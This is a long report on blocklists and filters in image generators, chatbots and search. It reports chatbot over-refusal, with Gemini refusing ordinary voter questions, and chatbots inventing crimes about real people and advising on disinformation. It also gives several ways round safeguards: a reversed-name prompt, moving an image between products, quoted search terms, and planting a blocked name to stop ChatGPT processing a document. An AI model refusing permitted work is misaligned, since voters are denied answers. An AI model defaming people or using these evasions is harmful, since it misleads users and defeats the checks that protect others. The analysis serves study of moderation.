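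The researchers based their prompts on news headlines, to resemble what people might plausibly request. From May to July they collected headlines from 31 news sites, some reputable and some not. They then chose eight politicians: Trump, Vance, Biden, Kamala Harris, Walz, Shapiro, Mark Kelly and Andy Beshear. The last four were possible running mates for Harris when the study began. Each politician had 25 headlines. When there were too few about a politician, the researchers took headlines about the party's presidential candidate and changed the name. They did this for 54 of the 200 headlines, including all 25 of Walz's.

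GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, turned each headline into a request for a photograph, keeping the names. It then paraphrased each request slightly, which gave 400 prompts in 200 pairs. The image models were OpenAI's DALL·E 3, Stability AI's Stable Image Core, and a modified open model used by StarryAI, a smaller service with an artistic focus. Each company received 7,200 requests over the period.

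| | OpenAI | Stability AI | StarryAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests blocked over 18 weeks | 17.0% | 14.8% | 0% |
| Blocked in a typical week before late October | 15–20% | almost none | none |
| Blocked in the last week of October | 15–20% | about 64% | none |
| If one wording was blocked, how often its paraphrase was too | 25% | 96% | no blocks |
| Names removed by rewriting | yes | no sign of it | no sign of it |

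OpenAI and Stability AI behaved very differently, although the first row makes them look alike. Until late October, Stability AI let through nearly everything. About two weeks before the election, its blocking rate rose 85-fold in a single week, from roughly three of the 400 prompts to about 64% of them. The higher rate lasted until two weeks after the election. About 98% of the prompts it ever blocked were blocked for exactly four weeks. Princeton SPIA's *Moderating Text-to-Image Content*, a summary from the researchers' school, notes that the company never announced the change.

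During those weeks Stability AI blocked 96% of the prompts about the candidates on the two tickets (Trump, Vance, Harris and Walz) and 31.5% of those about the other four politicians. A difference that large suggests a name blocklist. Harris's name might account for a good part of the 31.5%, because many headlines about Shapiro or Kelly discussed them as her possible running mates. Stability AI also nearly always treated a prompt and its paraphrase alike, which fits a name blocklist because paraphrasing usually leaves names in place. But a list of the four surnames would have blocked every prompt about the candidates, so either the entries were narrower or the company used some other method.

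Stability AI also had a filter before the emergency. It blocked the same two of the 400 prompts in every week of the study. One mentioned social media posts about drugs and sex, and the other concerned an accusation that Shapiro had covered up sexual harassment. Both came from published headlines, and the filter probably reacted to the sexual vocabulary.

OpenAI's blocks were much less predictable. When it blocked one wording of a request, it blocked the paraphrase only 25% of the time, compared with 17% for all requests, so a user could infer very little about one wording from the result for the other. It also changed its decisions on the same text from week to week, and blocked most of the affected prompts in fewer than half the weeks. Greene and colleagues attribute the inconsistency between paraphrases to the rewriting of prompts before they reach the image model.

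All the original prompts contained a politician's name, but only 1% of the rewritten ones did, or about 60 of nearly 6,000. Most of those were the "man named Vance" type. The researchers concluded that rewriting had effectively limited the usefulness of DALL·E 3 for political deepfakes. They checked the text of the prompts, not the faces in the pictures. That matters a little, because OpenAI's earlier trial had shown that DALL·E 3 could occasionally draw a public figure whom the prompt did not name.

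The researchers also compared the embeddings of the original and rewritten prompts by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and lower when their meanings differ. The weekly average never fell below 0.92. This confirms that rewriting kept most of the meaning, but a prompt can score high even after losing its most important detail. Replacing Harris's name with "a politician" hardly changes the score, though it makes the prompt useless to someone trying to make a fake of her.

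The companies also disagreed on what was unacceptable. When either OpenAI or Stability AI blocked a prompt, the other also blocked it about 10% of the time. Two unrelated filters with the same blocking rates would have overlapped about 16% of the time. Prompt rewriting explains part of the low overlap, since the two image models no longer received the same text.

Stability AI's block means that accurate tests of its service can differ depending on their date. A tester in mid-October would have found it almost unrestricted, while one a week or two later would have found most pictures of the candidates blocked. Shapiro, the project's director (not the governor), recommends continuing public audits of widely used systems, because companies have no obligation to disclose their policies.

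The study has limits. It used the services offered to developers, and consumer apps may have had additional checks. It left out open models, which people can run on their own computers with few or no safeguards. Microsoft, which has a large stake in OpenAI, supported the project. The study also did not examine whether anyone spread such pictures, but OpenAI reported rejecting more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates in the month before the election.

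### From 2025 to the 2026 midterms

In 2025 several companies relaxed their restrictions on public figures. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked six image and video generators to show fifteen politicians, technology leaders and other well-known people at a protest. *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) reports that Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, allowed all fifteen. Meta AI refused only Taylor Swift. ChatGPT allowed about half, including Vance, Harris and every candidate for mayor of New York. Google's Gemini was among the strictest until an October release, after which it made realistic pictures of Biden, Trump, Musk, Swift and the former New York governor Andrew Cuomo.

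OpenAI had changed its policy when it released a new image generator that spring. Public figures who did not want to appear in its pictures now had to fill in a form. This is in effect a blocklist to which people add their own names, and it protects those who know about the form. OpenAI's video app, Sora, instead depicted people only if they had registered their likeness and the user tagged them. It was the most restrictive of the six, yet Reality Defender, a company that detects AI fakes, made deepfakes with it within a day of its release.

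The Tow Center tested only one fairly mild scene, a protest, with fifteen people, so it could compare policies only broadly. A picture that gets past the filter also may not resemble the person. Grok and Meta AI both accepted requests for pictures of Zohran Mamdani, then a candidate for mayor, but neither produced one that looked like him.

In January 2026, X restricted Grok's image tools after a scandal over people using them to undress others in photographs. Name blocklists could not address this problem because the victim is in the uploaded photograph and the prompt does not have to contain a name. A blocklist of words for undressing would face the same difficulty Microsoft had with Swift, since people can describe clothing or nudity in many ways.

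People can also make election fakes without naming anyone. For its first tests in 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, asked six image generators for scenes and documents that might make people doubt a vote. All six produced convincing fakes that spring. The results included a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, a raid on a voter registration drive and a government memo about millions of ineligible voters. ChatGPT had refused to show ballot stuffing two years earlier, when Michigan Public (2024) compared it with Grok's new image generator.

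The Brennan Center repeated its tests in October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) found a real improvement at only one company, OpenAI. ChatGPT had occasionally made realistic fakes in the spring, but now consistently answered requests about election fraud with cartoons. Meta AI made a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled. Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its pictures. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) reports that Gemini kept an invisible watermark and that the three generators other than ChatGPT had changed little.

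OpenAI also fixed an inconsistency between two versions of ChatGPT. In the first round, the slower version would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a watermark labeling it fictional, and it refused to remove the watermark. The faster version removed it on request. A user who tried only the slower version in the spring would therefore have overestimated how well the safeguard worked. By October, the faster version drew a cartoon of the memo and the slower one refused the request.

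Some of the refusals that remained were only partial. In *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, Ahmed (2026) describes how testers asked Runway, an AI image and video company, for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots. Runway's tool drew the scene but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. When the testers gave the picture to Gemini, it put the ballots back. Prompt rewriting has the same weakness, since a user can take the generic politician it produces and edit the image in another company's product. Ahmed suggests an outright refusal may sometimes be better.

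For some products, the problem was the company's policy. During the tests, one of Grok's replies to the researchers was that election disinformation was not among its disallowed activities. A chatbot's description of its own rules is weak evidence of what they are. But if that reply was accurate, better filtering would not have helped, because the company had not decided to block such pictures.

OpenAI's improvement may also be narrower than the Brennan Center's results suggest. In the same month, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested OpenAI's new image generator with false claims about midterm candidates. According to NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026), it produced pictures supporting the claims in 80% of cases. The Brennan Center's prompts were mostly about ballots, officials and documents,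 whereas NewsGuard's were about particular people. OpenAI could have become much stricter about the first kind of prompt while remaining permissive about the second, which Midjourney and Stability AI had tried to block in 2024.

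## Blocked names and topics in chatbots

Companies block politicians' names in image generators because of what users might request. With the names that OpenAI blocked in ChatGPT, the risk was that a user could ask an innocent question about a real person and the chatbot could falsely accuse that person of a crime.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

On 26 November 2024, a Reddit user asked why ChatGPT could not say "David Mayer". The question spread over the following weekend, and people began trying other names. They soon found five more that ChatGPT could not say: Brian Hood, an Australian mayor; Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, American law professors; David Faber, a CNBC presenter; and Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection lawyer.

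Some users tried to trick ChatGPT into saying the name. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* describes a prompt that gave the name backwards and asked ChatGPT to read it from right to left, which produced the same error. The prompt did not contain the blocked string, so the filter must have been checking the reply. Zittrain found that a small change to the way ChatGPT wrote his name let the answer continue, which suggests that the filter looked for an exact match. In an essay reprinted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), he recalls that his students noticed the block at least a year before it became news. Sometimes the text stopped just before his name and sometimes a couple of syllables into it.

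OpenAI did not explain why the names broke the ChatGPT app but not its API for developers. One plausible reason is that OpenAI presents the app's answers to the public directly, while developers who use the API take on some of the responsibility for their own products.

OpenAI said little about the names either. It first said that ChatGPT sometimes withholds information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it removed that block by 3 December. According to The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024), a spokesman declined to comment on individual cases. A fuller answer might also have compromised privacy, since confirming that someone had asked for deletion would reveal something about that person.

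Several reporters asked ChatGPT to explain the block. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* quotes a reply from one test that suggested "privacy concerns, data biases, and incomplete datasets", while ChatGPT told The New York Times that it was not sure what had happened. Neither reply is evidence of why the block exists, because the model has no information about a filter that runs after it and can only produce a likely-sounding explanation.

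### What is known about the reasons

Hood's case is the best documented. In early 2023 members of the public told him that ChatGPT had listed him among the people found guilty of bribery at Note Printing Australia, a company owned by the country's central bank. Fortune (2023) reported his lawyers' account that Hood had alerted the authorities to the bribes and had never been charged. He threatened to sue for defamation and gave OpenAI 28 days to fix the problem. According to Ars Technica, the dispute ended that April, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements.

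About a month after Hood's threat, a reader commented on Techdirt that Hood's name broke ChatGPT. The timing makes it very likely that OpenAI blocked the name to keep its promise, although the company has not confirmed this. There is less evidence about the other names.

| Name | On record | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Jonathan Turley | ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment claim against him. He wrote about it in April 2023 but did not sue. | OpenAI blocked his name because he complained publicly. |
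| Guido Scorza | He posted in 2023 about using EU privacy law to have ChatGPT's data on him deleted. | OpenAI responded to his request by blocking his name. |
| David Mayer | OpenAI said a tool had flagged the name by mistake. | The tool was handling a privacy request from someone with that name. |
| David Faber | No known complaint. | He may have made a privacy request. |
| Jonathan Zittrain | He had not asked for a block and did not know why there was one. | No convincing theory. |

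Reporters tested two other explanations. The New York Times cites work by both Turley and Zittrain in its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, but 404 Media found that the names of other writers cited there caused no error. Ars Technica tried Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia who had sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, and ChatGPT wrote his name normally. So a lawsuit did not automatically put someone on the list, and Turley got there without one. (Walters lost his case in May 2025.)

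It is unclear whether the five remaining names are still blocked in 2026. The latest dated test of any of them appears to be from April 2025, when MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, asked ChatGPT about Turley several times and got the old error message. ChatGPT has changed a great deal since then, and OpenAI does not publish the list.

### Why silence is the easy remedy

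Developers cannot correct a language model's false claim about a person the way an editor corrects a newspaper article. The model consists of billions of numbers that together determine which text is likely to come next, and the claim that Hood took bribes is not stored in any particular group of them. The model may never have encountered that claim. More likely, it had learned that his name appears near words such as "bribery" and produced a fluent sentence that gave him the wrong role.

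OpenAI could train the model further on correct answers about Hood, but that takes time, may change answers on other subjects, and might not stop a differently worded question from bringing the falsehood back. A filter on his name avoids these problems, which makes it attractive to a company facing a lawyer's deadline. Techdirt considers such blocks the cheapest way to avoid nuisance threats but doubts they can last, because the number of people who might complain is practically unlimited. It would rather hold users responsible if they publish a chatbot's claims without checking them.

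The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, also puts pressure on companies by requiring them to keep personal data accurate. People can demand that a company correct or delete false data about them without having to show that the error damaged their reputation. They can also demand that it disclose what data it holds about them.

The Austrian privacy group noyb has used these rights in two complaints about ChatGPT. *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (noyb, 2024) summarises the first, which concerned a public figure's date of birth. Fortune (2024) identified him as Max Schrems, the group's founder. ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date instead of stating that it didn't have the information. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. It said it could block data on prompts that contained his name,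 but only by blocking all information about him.

The second complaint, noyb (2025), concerned a much more serious falsehood. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had never been in public life, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The crimes were invented, but the answer included his real home town and the correct number of sons. Holmen wrote to OpenAI and received a standard reply.

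noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) argues that hiding a false statement is not enough, because the GDPR covers data a company processes internally as well as data it shows to others. The group asked the Norwegian regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model until its answers about Holmen were accurate, and to temporarily limit the processing of his data during the investigation. In practice, that limit could look a lot like a name block, so noyb mainly objects to a block as the final remedy.

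Much depends on whether the model contains any false data to delete. noyb maintains that the incorrect data may still be in the system after a block. But a made-up story differs from a wrong database entry because the model composes it anew each time. If nothing false is stored, OpenAI has a better argument that it should only have to control the output. The accuracy rule's wording also helps OpenAI a little, since inaccurate data must be "erased or rectified" and a block at least hides the falsehood. But a person who asks for a correction wants ChatGPT to give the right date of birth, which a block cannot provide.

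Lawyers also disagree about a prior question, whether every invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026), Jansen answered that it depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. The story about Holmen would presumably count, because ChatGPT presented it as fact and gave his full name.

No regulator has settled the question. The Austrian authority decided in September 2024 that it was not solely responsible for the first complaint, and by January 2025 the case had reached a complaints unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission. noyb's list of cases, *Artificial Intelligence*, still showed it as pending in autumn 2026, almost two and a half years after filing. The Irish commission took the lead on Holmen's complaint in June 2025 and was still handling it in October 2026.

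In some cases, OpenAI uses a less drastic approach than blocking a name. ChatGPT now searches the web when a user asks who somebody is, and noyb acknowledges that ChatGPT has stopped calling Holmen a murderer. This doesn't change what the model would produce without a search, but it lets users get correct information about a person, which a name block prevents.

### What a name block costs

A name blocklist cannot tell apart people with the same name. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who asks ChatGPT to sort a class list that includes a pupil called David Mayer. ChatGPT would have refused the whole task. In The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024), the Oxford computer scientist Reuben Binns says that data protection needs some way to distinguish people who share a name. A filter could in principle do this by looking for other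 details nearby, such as a profession or a town.

David Mayer, a theatre historian in Manchester, had already suffered from this kind of matching because a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had once used his name as an alias. His family told The New York Times that his travel plans were thwarted, his payments frozen and his academic correspondence blocked until he died in 2023 at 94. OpenAI would not say whether his troubles were connected to ChatGPT's error.

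A block also suppresses true information. When Zittrain asked ChatGPT who had founded the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard research institute on the internet, it named two of his colleagues and left him out. When he pressed it, it started to add to the answer and then stopped. The first reply is arguably worse than the second, because a reader would have no reason to think that anyone was missing. In Hood's case, the block hid that he had exposed the bribery, so someone who had heard the false story could not use ChatGPT to find out that it was false.

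Turley (2024), in *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, complains that OpenAI's choice left him "either … seen falsely as a felon or … unseen entirely". He asks whether people should have a right to be known as well as a right to be forgotten, and notes that American law offers no precedent for one. He reports that Microsoft's Bing, which used an OpenAI model, had repeated the false harassment claim in 2023. A name block in ChatGPT does not affect other products that run on the same model.

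Blocking names also creates a security problem. If a blocked name ends the session whenever ChatGPT writes it, anyone who puts that name in a document can interfere with ChatGPT's attempts to summarise or quote the document. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, demonstrated this with an image, in a way that a user might not have noticed. Ars Technica pointed out that a website's owner could use the same method to keep ChatGPT from processing a page, and that ChatGPT would probably be unable to answer questions about Ars Technica's own article on the blocked names. Such interruptions matter more as people leave more of their reading to chatbots. A filter that removed only the name from the answer would be much harder to abuse in this way.

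### Blocked topics before ChatGPT

Blocking a topic is harder than blocking a name, because people can raise a topic in many different words. Microsoft had this problem with Zo, a chatbot it launched in December 2016. Users had gotten its predecessor, Tay, to post racist messages in less than a day, so Microsoft made Zo avoid politics and religion.

In 2018 Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin, a journalist writing for Quartz, told Microsoft's chatbot Zo that she was sometimes bullied for being Muslim. Zo replied that it had no interest in chatting about religion. When she left out the mention of being Muslim, Zo replied sympathetically and asked what had happened. Microsoft did not publish Zo's rules, but the different reply after removing one detail strongly suggests a keyword trigger. The apparent rule blocked a request for comfort because the message included the reason for it.

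Zo also brought up forbidden topics when users hadn't asked about them. In 2017, when a BuzzFeed News reporter asked it about healthcare, it replied that the Quran was very violent. Microsoft shut Zo down in 2019.

### Election questions in ten languages

Microsoft and Google used topic blocks again in 2024, this time for elections. AI Forensics, a European research organisation, had helped show that about a third of Copilot's answers on Swiss and German elections in 2023 contained factual errors. It and the Dutch news programme Nieuwsuur then asked chatbots for campaign strategies. Copilot recommended spreading false information about the EU through anonymous channels, using slogans such as one claiming that the EU wanted to ban Dutch cheese. Both companies responded by making their chatbots refuse election questions.

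In *Chatbots*, a July 2024 report from AI Forensics, Romano, Stanusch and colleagues measured how consistently the refusals worked. They first deleted election-related words from a prompt, one at a time, until the chatbot answered. Fewer words triggered a refusal from Microsoft's Copilot than from Google's Gemini. In Polish, only one word seemed to affect Copilot, which answered nine of the ten prompts.

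For the main test, they wrote 100 questions that voters might ask, half about the European Parliament election and half about the US presidential election. They translated these into nine other languages and asked Copilot each version twice. It refused to answer 50% of the European questions and 54% of the American ones, but the refusal rate varied greatly by language.

| Language | Refused, EU election | Refused, US election |
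|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 96% |
| Polish | 80% | 68% |
| Italian | 74% | about 50% |
| French | 72% | 74% |
| Spanish | 58% | about 50% |
| German | 28% | about 20% |
| Romanian | 20–30% | 64% |
| Greek | 20–30% | about 20% |

Copilot answered most election questions in German, even though German has more native speakers in the EU than any other language. In another test, across five languages, the researchers changed only the term for the election. Copilot refused 81% of the questions with "European parliamentary" and 62% of those with "Euro".

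A keyword blocklist written in English and only partly translated would produce results like these, and so might a classifier trained mostly on English examples. Romano and colleagues describe the safeguard as a layer that scores a conversation's risk and blocks it above a threshold, which is closer to a classifier, but they were studying it from outside. They saw that the refusal was a stock phrase in a separate part of the web page, so it evidently did not come from the model.

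Gemini was far stricter. It refused 98 of the 100 questions the researchers entered by hand in five languages. The two exceptions were requests in German for the latest election news, which it answered with mostly irrelevant links to YouTube Music. ChatGPT had no comparable block and usually answered in detail, though not always correctly. For example, it stated that no EU country makes voting in European elections compulsory, when five do. Democracy Reporting International's *Inconsistent and Unreliable* reports much the same pattern in a separate study from June 2024. Gemini refused everything, Copilot refused in English but made mistakes in other languages, and ChatGPT almost never refused.

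Like the blocks on names, the election block did not apply to developers using the APIs. The researchers sent the ten original campaign prompts to three Gemini models and eight OpenAI models this way, and it stopped none of the 110 requests. Five of the models gave advice on how to dissuade Dutch people from voting. One Gemini model suggested false claims about registration deadlines, a topic Google's own chatbot would not have discussed.

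It is debatable whether refusing is the right policy. Most of the questions in the main test were harmless, so Gemini's near-perfect score means it turned away almost every voter with an ordinary question. But Google was right to worry about the answers. AfricTivistes, an African civic technology network, put fourteen questions to five chatbots in French and Wolof before Senegal's 2024 legislative elections. About 44% of the replies were partly or completely wrong, and only 21% were fully correct. Gemini mostly declined and directed users to reliable sources, which AfricTivistes considered responsible when a chatbot cannot guarantee accuracy. A refusal with a link to the electoral commission seems a reasonable compromise. Copilot's practice in 2024 was harder to defend because that protection depended on the language of the voter's question.

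Microsoft later improved Copilot's election safeguards in German, according to AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group that had studied three German state elections. Gemini still declined many questions about elections and politicians when TechCrunch tested it in March 2025. The detailed measurements are two years old, so they are a poor guide to what either chatbot refuses in late 2026.

In 2024 it was uncertain whether chatbots fell under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires very large platforms and search engines to reduce risks to elections. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) still described the rules as unsettled. Heute's *EU greift durch* (2026) reports that the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, with stricter duties to meet by the end of November. OpenAI, which had no election block in the 2024 tests, therefore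 has to address risks to elections, but the law lets it do so with better answers instead of refusals.

### Answers that disappear

Chinese chatbots must avoid many more topics, and some of them withdraw answers that the user has already started reading. This became widely known outside China in January 2025, when millions of people installed the app of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The Guardian reported that a user in Mexico asked the app whether free speech was a legitimate right in China. The app displayed the model's reasoning about whether to mention the crackdown on protests in Hong Kong and the persecution of human rights lawyers. It then replaced the text with a suggestion to talk about maths, coding and logic instead.

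DeepSeek's mechanism resembles the one that blocked "David Mayer". But OpenAI's block kept the chatbot from making false claims about individuals, whereas DeepSeek's removed a substantially true answer because Chinese rules make providers responsible for political content.

DeepSeek also published the model itself, so people could run it on other computers without the app's filter, and answers no longer vanished. This removed only part of the censorship, because the model had learned in training to refuse some political questions or repeat the government's position.

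These rules remain in force. The national standard mentions both keywords and classifiers, so users can't tell which kind of check removed a vanished answer. If a provider checked each answer before displaying it, users would see an ordinary refusal and could not tell that the model had written an answer.

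## Blocked queries in search

Unlike a chatbot, which composes its answers, a search service selects from existing pages, posts and photographs. Blocking a search hides this material without deleting it, so people can often find it another way. How well the block works depends partly on the stage of the search at which the company applies its list.

Suppose a video site wants to keep people away from clips about homemade fireworks. When someone types "homemade", the site could leave "homemade fireworks" out of the suggestions. It could also refuse the query (the text typed into the search box), or accept it but remove the clips from the results. If software labels clips by what they show, the site could ban the label "fireworks", so that searches relying on labels would find nothing. Leaving out a suggestion is the mildest of these measures, since anyone can type the rest of the phrase.

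Google combines several protections against child sexual abuse material, including ones that keep its search engine from suggesting related searches and from showing the material in its results (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, 2026). Google was working on the results by 2013, when its chairman, Eric Schmidt, wrote that more than 200 people had spent three months developing technology to keep the material out of them. International Business Times' *Battling Child Pornography* reports that the changes covered about 100,000 queries.

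### Taylor Swift on X

In January 2024, the fake sexual images of Taylor Swift from Microsoft's Designer tool drew tens of millions of views on X before the posts came down. By Saturday 27 January, searches for her name on X returned an error message. CNN's *Searches for Taylor Swift on X come up empty* reports that results still appeared under two of the site's tabs. Results appeared under every tab if the user put the name in quotation marks or typed "AND" between the first name and the surname.

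On Monday, users could still get around X's block on some Taylor Swift searches by putting her name in quotation marks, according to the Associated Press' *X blocks some Taylor Swift searches as deepfake explicit images circulate* (2024). X lifted the block on Tuesday, according to the agency's *X restores Taylor Swift searches after deepfake explicit images triggered temporary block* (2024).

X had blocked some variations of the name. The Independent's *X blocks searches for Taylor Swift over explicit AI images* mentions that "taylorswift" and "Taylor Swift AI" produced the same error. It is therefore odd that the block failed when the name was in quotation marks, since they don't change its letters and a plain substring match would still have caught it. X's search probably handles quoted phrases separately, and the block probably covered only ordinary queries.

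The block also hid everything else people had posted about one of the world's most famous singers. X called the block temporary, and the error message users saw included the words "it's not your fault". Nobody seems to have measured whether the block reduced views of the images, which had already spread widely and could still reach people through their feeds.

### Gorillas in Google Photos

Google Photos, an app launched in May 2015, labels what each picture shows so that people can search their photographs. Within a couple of months, it had grouped pictures of Jacky Alciné, a Black programmer in Brooklyn, and a Black friend under the heading "Gorillas". CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans* reports that Alciné posted a screenshot on Twitter and a senior Google engineer replied about two hours later.

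In a 2018 WIRED article that the AI Incident Database reproduces, a spokesperson confirmed that Google had removed "gorilla" from searches and image tags after the incident. The company was also blocking "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey".

This emergency measure lasted at least until May 2023, almost eight years later, when The New York Times tested the app again with 44 images of people, animals and objects (*Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023)). According to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023), the app found the cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although the collection included several of these. There appears to be no later dated test, so Google may have restored the labels since.

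This is one of the more reliable uses of a blocklist, because Google's software assigns the labels and users can't get around the block by changing their spelling. As long as the app never applies the label "gorilla", it cannot repeat that insult, and the main drawback is for people looking for their zoo photographs. But banning a label does not make the classifier any better at recognising people. When WIRED's reporters also searched for "African american", they got only a picture of a grazing antelope.

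### Words for undressing apps

In September 2023, 24 million people visited websites that use AI to remove the clothes from photographs of real people, according to an estimate by the social network analysis company Graphika (Murphy, 2023, *‘Nudify’ apps that use AI to undress women in photos are soaring*). TikTok blocked searches for "undress", a popular search term for these services, and warned users that the word might be associated with content that broke its rules. Meta began blocking such terms after reporters asked about them, according to the Taipei Times (2023). X had still not done so a week later, as Vice's *X Lags Behind TikTok, Meta In Restricting ‘Nudify’ Apps* reports.

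"Undress" is also an ordinary word, so the block affects people looking for videos about Victorian clothing. Shorter entries can block searches that are even less related to their target. In 2023, TikTok tried to block a QAnon conspiracy slogan whose abbreviation ends in "WGA". EMARKETER's *Threads and TikTok struggle to block misinformation and conspiracies* explains that TikTok accidentally blocked "WGA" on its own, which also blocked searches about the Writers Guild of America and its strike. Meanwhile, Meta blocked all searches about COVID-19 on Threads, including the word "vaccines", and called the block temporary.

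Many undressing services find customers through ads, which a search block does not affect because people see them without searching. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* counted at least 11,336 such ads on Meta's platforms since February 2026. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of them, but they had already reached millions of users.

Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* found that the search functions in Apple's and Google's app stores directed users to undressing apps. Apple removed 15 apps after hearing about the findings, and Google said it had suspended many. Removing an app is more thorough than blocking a word, because customers then can't find the app in the store under any spelling.

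### Missing AI summaries

Google often puts an AI Overview, a summary written by a language model, above the usual list of links. Around the beginning of October 2025, the technology site The Verge noticed that the query "does trump show signs of dementia" did not produce one. Gülen (2025) reports in *Google AI blocks Trump dementia query summaries* that Google displayed a message that an AI Overview was not available for this search, but produced summaries for similar questions about Joe Biden and Barack Obama. Rhian Lubin of The Independent found the same difference between Trump and Biden when she asked about "cognitive decline".

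These results are consistent with a rule about Trump, but they don't show whether Google used a name blocklist, a classifier for sensitive subjects or a check on the finished summary. According to MobileSyrup, Google told The Independent that its systems decide automatically when an AI response would be useful and are "not always 100 percent consistent". Reporters tried only a few queries, so some of the difference could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why queries about the same name failed for several news outlets.

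*Google appears to block searches about Trump's mental health* (AlterNet, 2025) describes tests by Newsweek that show what a user could miss when a summary is withheld. For Obama and George W. Bush, the summary stated that there was no credible public evidence of dementia. For Biden, it mentioned continuing speculation and public concern. A company has good reasons not to let a language model summarise rumours about anyone's health, but those reasons apply to all four presidents. Withholding a summary is less restrictive than X's block on Swift, because a search engine can still show ordinary links.

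### New spellings on Instagram

The best-known evidence that people adapt to a search block comes from Instagram. In 2012, it stopped showing results for some hashtags, the words users attach to posts so that others can find them, that promoted eating disorders, and it put warnings on others. Stevie Chancellor and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology studied the effects using 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. The university described their work in *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016).

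The researchers started with 17 restricted tags and looked for altered spellings of each, such as doubled or swapped letters. They found about 40 per tag on average, and the alterations became more complex over time. Users of the altered tags showed 15% to 30% more participation and support, measured by activity such as likes and comments. Posts with these tags also mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts in the wider community.

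*#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up study of over two million posts, found that altered spellings became more frequent and moved further from the original word. A fuzzy filter that allows one edit from "anorexia" catches the second spelling in the title but misses the third. Newcomers drove the change, though they might be expected to copy established members. Users of the more extreme spellings tended to stay active for longer, and their posts received more likes.

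These results show that the community survived the restrictions and found ways to keep using tags. They are weaker evidence that the restrictions made anyone more ill, even though the university's headline said that banning words "makes it worse". The researchers had no similar community without a ban for comparison. People who took the trouble to learn a coded tag may have been more committed, or more unwell, to begin with. The researchers also couldn't count the people who searched for a restricted tag, found nothing and gave up, because those people didn't post.

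### Searches for child abuse material

In July 2013 the British prime minister, David Cameron, publicly called on Google and Microsoft to act against searches for child sexual abuse material. That month, Microsoft's Bing began showing warnings in the UK for search terms on a list from a police unit. In November, Google announced warnings on 13,000 queries. ITPro's *Google and Microsoft search blocks won't halt spread of online child abuse* reports that experts doubted the measures would stop the trade in this material.

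Steel (2015), in *Web-based child pornography*, used public search-volume statistics to see whether the measures had an effect. He tracked the Google search volume of 72 English terms from January 2011 to August 2014. At least 75% of each term's related queries were clearly about abuse material. For comparison, he also tracked 100 terms for adult pornography. Searches for abuse material fell by 67%, beginning in July 2013, while searches for adult pornography stayed level.

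Steel also checked Yandex, a Russian search engine that had not introduced similar measures. Searches for abuse material stayed level there, which makes a worldwide loss of interest less likely and suggests that few people moved from Google to Yandex. They could still have moved to file-sharing networks or dark web sites, which Steel did not measure.

The fall began in July, about four months before Google announced its warnings, so the publicity may have frightened some people off before the technical measures could. When Cameron praised Google in November, he credited a recent deterrence campaign with a drop of only 20%. Google and Microsoft changed their results, filtered queries and added warnings in the same period, so Steel could not separate the effects of these measures.

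The second major study concerns Pornhub, a legal pornography site. Its owner, Aylo, keeps a list of more than 28,000 banned search terms in several languages, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *reThink chatbot evaluation*. From February 2021, British users who searched for a banned term saw a warning that the material was illegal and details of Stop It Now, an anonymous support service. In March 2022, Aylo added reThink, a chatbot with prewritten replies that directs users to the service.

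Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, counted about 4.4 million warnings by the end of August 2023. In the one year with detailed records, nearly 2.2 million browser sessions had at least one warning, and almost 82% of these had only one. In 5,637 sessions, users kept triggering warnings with no apparent effect on what they searched for.

The 82% figure may overstate deterrence, because many people might have made only one such search even without a warning. The researchers had no data from before the warnings, so they couldn't check. Some of the listed terms were also ambiguous, and a person who triggered a warning by accident had no reason to repeat the search. One person could account for many sessions by using several devices or private browsing.

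Aylo switched the chatbot off for about a month in summer 2023, which let the researchers make a better comparison. They measured the share of searches that triggered a warning in three successive Julys.

| July | What users saw | Searches that triggered a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Warning only | 0.101% |
| 2022 | Warning and chatbot | 0.080% |
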